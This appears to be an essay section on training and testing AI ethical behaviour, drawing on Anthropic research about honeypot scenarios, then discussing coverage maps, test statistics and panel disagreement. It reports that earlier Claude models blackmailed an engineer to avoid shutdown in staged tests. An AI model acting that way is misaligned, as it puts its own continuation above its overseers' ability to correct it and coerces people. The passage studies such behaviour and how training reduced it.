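Anthropic's work on its Claude models offers the strongest evidence that a system can behave well far from its examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in staged scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and one of them, Opus 4, did so in up to 96% of runs. Such scenarios are called honeypots because they give the model an opportunity to misbehave. According to the technical report, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation much like the one in the test. This reduced misbehaviour on three honeypots only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers had the assistant also discuss its values and ethics in each response, the rate fell to about 3%.

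Next they tried training on material that barely resembled the test. In this "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant advises them, whereas in the honeypots the AI system faces the dilemma and has to act. The new dataset was 28 times smaller than the larger set of honeypot transcripts but produced the same improvement. It also gave the best result on a separate automated assessment of the model's behaviour, where training on near-copies of the honeypots had not helped. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning in the responses. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

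In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results suggest that explained examples can generalize to a much wider range of situations than bare verdicts can. That may be a reason to record the experts' explanations in a moral repository, although the researchers trained the model and did not test the effect of only giving it explained cases to read.

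The same report gives evidence that gaps matter. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure largely to a gap in the safety training. It was nearly all conversations, but in the honeypots the model could use software tools, for example to send email. They hypothesize that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned from its first, general training, including science fiction about dangerous AI systems. Adding tool descriptions to existing training conversations made the model improve faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. The lack of this one feature had therefore made much of the training on other matters less effective.

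In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a honeypot when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Few people would include the system's name in a list of features.

### Whether good character makes a map unnecessary

Hollander's proposal to train and test AI systems with a coverage map drew on this work by Anthropic. A commenter on his post thought the map was largely unnecessary for a developer with Anthropic's approach, because if a model behaves well out of good character, covering more situations should add little. The commenter noted that we do not expect more experienced chief executives to be more ethical, but thought the map might still be useful to developers who do not rely on character, or where later training could erode a model's character.

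Hollander replied that the map is meant to find where character training worked and where it failed unnoticed, for example when oversight is weak, incentives conflict or several AI systems interact. He did not expect it to make a model more ethical. He argued that relying on character makes this search more important, because an instruction to be good does not mention price-fixing or a rule that changes halfway through a project, and so leaves more situations unexamined.

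Anthropic's experiments support the commenter on training and Hollander on testing. Training a model on advice about users' dilemmas improved its conduct in its own dilemmas, so the developers did not need an example for every kind of temptation. But they could not have predicted from the model's good behaviour in conversation that it would blackmail someone when it had an email account. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation honeypots, the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone. It still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, a difference the blackmail score alone would not have shown.

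Whether character survives later training is still partly an open question. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that started out better behaved kept their lead through further reinforcement learning, but this further training rewarded harmlessness. The experiment did not test anything like Hollander's main worry, an AI chief executive trained over long periods to make money. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail tests. But Kutasov and colleagues caution that the perfect score of one of these models, Opus 4.5, is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". They cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests leave out.

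### What 64 matches in 100 mean

Testing a repository on new situations is most informative when the editors also record coverage. Suppose they collect 100 new situations about confidences. They find that 80 have a near precedent under a rule fixed beforehand, and that the precedent's verdict matches the majority verdict of a human panel in 64 of those 80. Coverage is then 80%, the precedents are right in 80% of the situations they cover (64 of 80), and the repository gives a right answer in 64% of all situations. Of the remaining 36 situations, 20 need a new case. The other 16 have a near precedent that gives the wrong answer, so the editors should look for a missing feature or a bad verdict.

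The AI system that uses the repository also has to answer all 100, and its results could look like this.

| | Situations | System matches the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Near precedent, verdict matches the panel's | 64 | 62 |
| Near precedent, verdict differs | 16 | 6 |
| No near precedent | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

The system scores 82%, while the precedents alone would score 64%. It was right in 14 of the 20 situations that the repository does not cover, mostly because of the model. Someone who saw only the 82% could not tell how much the repository had contributed, or how the system would score with a weaker model.

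The simplest remedy is to run the test again without the repository. If the model then scores 78%, the cases appear to have added 4 points, but 100 situations are too few to be sure. The repository might have changed ten results, seven for the better and three for the worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The effect of the gaps is also hard to estimate. The system was right in 85% of covered situations and 70% of uncovered ones, but with only 20 uncovered situations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

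### When the panel disagrees

All these figures treat the panel's verdict as correct. If people in general split 60–40 on a situation, a panel of three will side with the minority about 35% of the time. Each of Delphi's labels came from three crowd workers, according to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021). Suppose 30 of the 80 covered situations were this divisive, and every precedent agreed with the wider majority. About 11 of the precedents would still conflict with the panel. Many of the 16 mismatches could therefore come from the choice of panellists rather than a failure of the precedents. With a panel of 15, the expected number of conflicts falls to about six.

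Russo and colleagues compare the proportion of people who find an action acceptable with the proportion of a model's answers that call it acceptable, so they don't need a single correct answer. If 60% of people find an action acceptable and a model calls it acceptable every time, the model gets a perfect score under majority scoring but a gap of 0.4 under their measure. On their dilemmas, the GPT models had an average gap of 0.25. The gap rose to about 0.34 where opinion was almost evenly divided, because the models often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable". The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy, accounted for 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values accounted for 35.2%.

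The better kind of scoring depends on what the system has to do. An assistant holding a secret must either tell it or keep it, so the editors need a verdict. An assistant advising someone about a secret can explain that people disagree, so the proportions are more useful.

### The test writer's blind spots

Larger panels do not help with situations that nobody thought to test. A test set is also a collection of situations, so it can have gaps too. If the people who wrote 40 cases about adults also write the 100 test situations, those will probably be about adults too, and the score won't measure how well the system handles children's secrets.

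An automated judge can share the weaknesses of the system it assesses. When Kutasov and colleagues chose training examples with Anthropic's usual model for scoring responses, the results were worse than when they simply checked that the assistant had not done the wrong thing each situation tempted it to do. They think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in those situations.

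Drawing test situations at random from users' conversations keeps the writer's preferences out of the selection. However, the tests will still lack any situation missing from those conversations, and a sample of 100 will miss most rare kinds of situation. People with other backgrounds could write additional tests. A public trial like Delphi's would bring in questions that no specialist would ask, but it would risk giving some users harmful answers.

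The editors can also apply a coverage measure to the test itself. If they sorted their 100 situations into the 18 cells of the confidences grid, they might find none in which the assistant has promised secrecy and a stranger then asks about the secret. The repository has no such cases either. The score of 82% would then provide no evidence about those situations, and the editors would know which ones to write next.
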